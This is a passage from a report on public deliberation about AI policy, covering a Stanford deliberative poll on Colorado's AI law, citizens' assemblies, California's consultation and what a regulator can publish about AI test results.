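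The final report records no response from any Swiss authority. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and explore how to use them in future debates, but no official had promised to respond.

### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

A deliberative poll measures how opinions change when people learn about a subject. Researchers survey a sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then take the survey again. A control group answers the same questions without taking part in the discussions. If opinions change only among the participants, the change probably came from the deliberation rather than from something like a news story.

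Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a poll, which the lab held in October 2025 on a Colorado law about AI systems that help make decisions in areas like jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

These numbers limit how small a difference the poll can detect. If about half of each group supports a proposal, the margin of error for the difference between participants and controls is about nine percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise. But a Colorado legislator who wanted to know whether informed constituents differed from other voters could trust only a very large difference between the two groups.

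In an earlier forum that the lab held with Meta, people who had never used AI chatbots were at first much less willing than users to accept chatbots that give offence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that such gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after deliberation, as both groups moved towards each other. Each group may have learned something from the other, or people may have shifted because they dislike standing out in a small group. Asking the participants again a few months later would help to distinguish between these explanations.

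Colorado rewrote its law the following year. The governor had appointed a working group, which agreed unanimously on a proposal in March, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the new law relies on existing discrimination law instead of a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies that use the systems no longer have to complete lengthy impact assessments. The lab's description of the poll doesn't name any official who had agreed to respond to it, and the new law's passage is not evidence that lawmakers used the results.

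### Whether public deliberation is worth the trouble

The best argument for these methods is that they address questions that evidence leaves open. A panel of ordinary people has as good a claim as any expert to decide how much risk a hospital should bear for a bank's benefit, even without special knowledge of cyberattacks. Its members don't need to win an election or please a client. The losing side may also accept a decision more readily if people like themselves weighed the arguments.

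Several recent proposals rely on this argument. The University of Edinburgh article *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments. Independence would protect such an assembly from pressure, but it would also mean that nobody had to carry out its recommendations.

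Efforts to bring evidence into public debate most often fail by having no effect. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. In June 2026 the committee was still asking for one, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. An assembly that meets and is then ignored may be worse than none, because its members give up several days and learn that it made no difference.

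Organisers can also decide much of the outcome by choosing the question. In November 2025 six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a deliberative forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford FSI describes the topic as how companies should develop and release AI agents. Participants could tell a company which safeguards they wanted, and the company could act on the answer without a new law. But a forum about how to develop and release agents gives little room to somebody who thinks they should not exist.

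An assembly mostly takes time. Forty people meeting for four days spend 160 person-days between them, in addition to the work of staff and speakers and months of preparation. That is reasonable for a national policy, but there isn't enough time to do it for a single release four weeks away. A regulator should therefore use an assembly to help set its if-then rules in advance. It could ask the assembly, for instance, how many extra break-ins at hospitals would be too many, whatever the benefit elsewhere. Testers could then apply the answer to each new model.

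Open consultations are faster and reach more people, but they draw on whoever chooses to take part. Engaged California, a state programme, opened a questionnaire on AI and work to every resident in May 2026. The state then planned to choose smaller discussion groups by lottery from the respondents, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Those groups would therefore also consist of people who had volunteered. In October Newsroom America relayed the governor's announcement that the strongest support went to holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource needs, and setting rules for safe use. These are more safely read as ideas that interested Californians raised than as what Californians in general want, which is how the announcement presents them. The state says the recommendations will help guide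 policy but does not say which decisions they will affect.

A regulator that commissions an assembly or a poll can avoid the worst of these problems by making three commitments before it starts. Opposing sides should both approve the briefing materials. Participants should be able to call their own witnesses and change the question. A named official should answer every recommendation in writing within, say, 90 days and give a reason for each refusal.

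### What the public can debate when results are secret

None of these channels works well if people can't see what they are meant to discuss. When the US government kept its testing framework unpublished, a university could not send the government research on whether the threshold was sensible, and a citizens' assembly could not have said whether the threshold was too lax. Secrecy also creates a form of information capture that counting citations would not detect. If only the agency and the developer know a test result, the developer is the only outsider who can argue about it.

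Some secrecy is still necessary, but the regulator can usually publish enough for people to debate the decision.

| If this stays secret | People cannot debate | What the regulator can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Whether the government accepts too much risk, or too little | The threshold in plain words, such as "can break into a defended company network alone" |
| The test result | Whether the government followed its own rule | Number of attempts and successes, and whether the testers finished |
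| The test questions | Whether the test was any good | The design, and old questions the testers no longer use |
| Working attacks and unrepaired flaws | Very little about policy | A count and severity rating, with details after the repair |
| The reasons for the decision | Who gains, who bears the risk, and whether that is fair | The options considered, the expected effects on each group, and any dissent |

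Publishing even a plain test result can be dangerous. If the tests show that the cyber model can break into a widely used hospital system, attackers could learn which system to target. The regulator could warn the hospitals first, then publish the result without the system's name and commit to a date for releasing the rest. An independent reviewer with access to the secret file should have to approve any extension, since officials may otherwise keep postponing the release of an embarrassing result.

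Publication can mislead people too. The same result could appear under the headline "Government test finds AI can hack companies" or "AI fails 19 out of 20 hacking attempts". For the cyber model, a fair public summary would explain that it broke into a practice network with nobody defending it once in 20 attempts, and that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The summary would also cover who could be harmed, what the regulator decided and when it will look again.

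Who presents the summary also affects whether people believe it. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, 42% in the Swiss authorities and 10% in technology companies. The low response rate makes the exact figures uncertain, and trust in how an institution uses AI is different from trust in what it reports. But the gap is large enough that a regulator should hesitate before letting a developer announce its own test results. In a country where fewer people trust the authorities, the regulator might ask a university to check the summary and publish comments alongside it.
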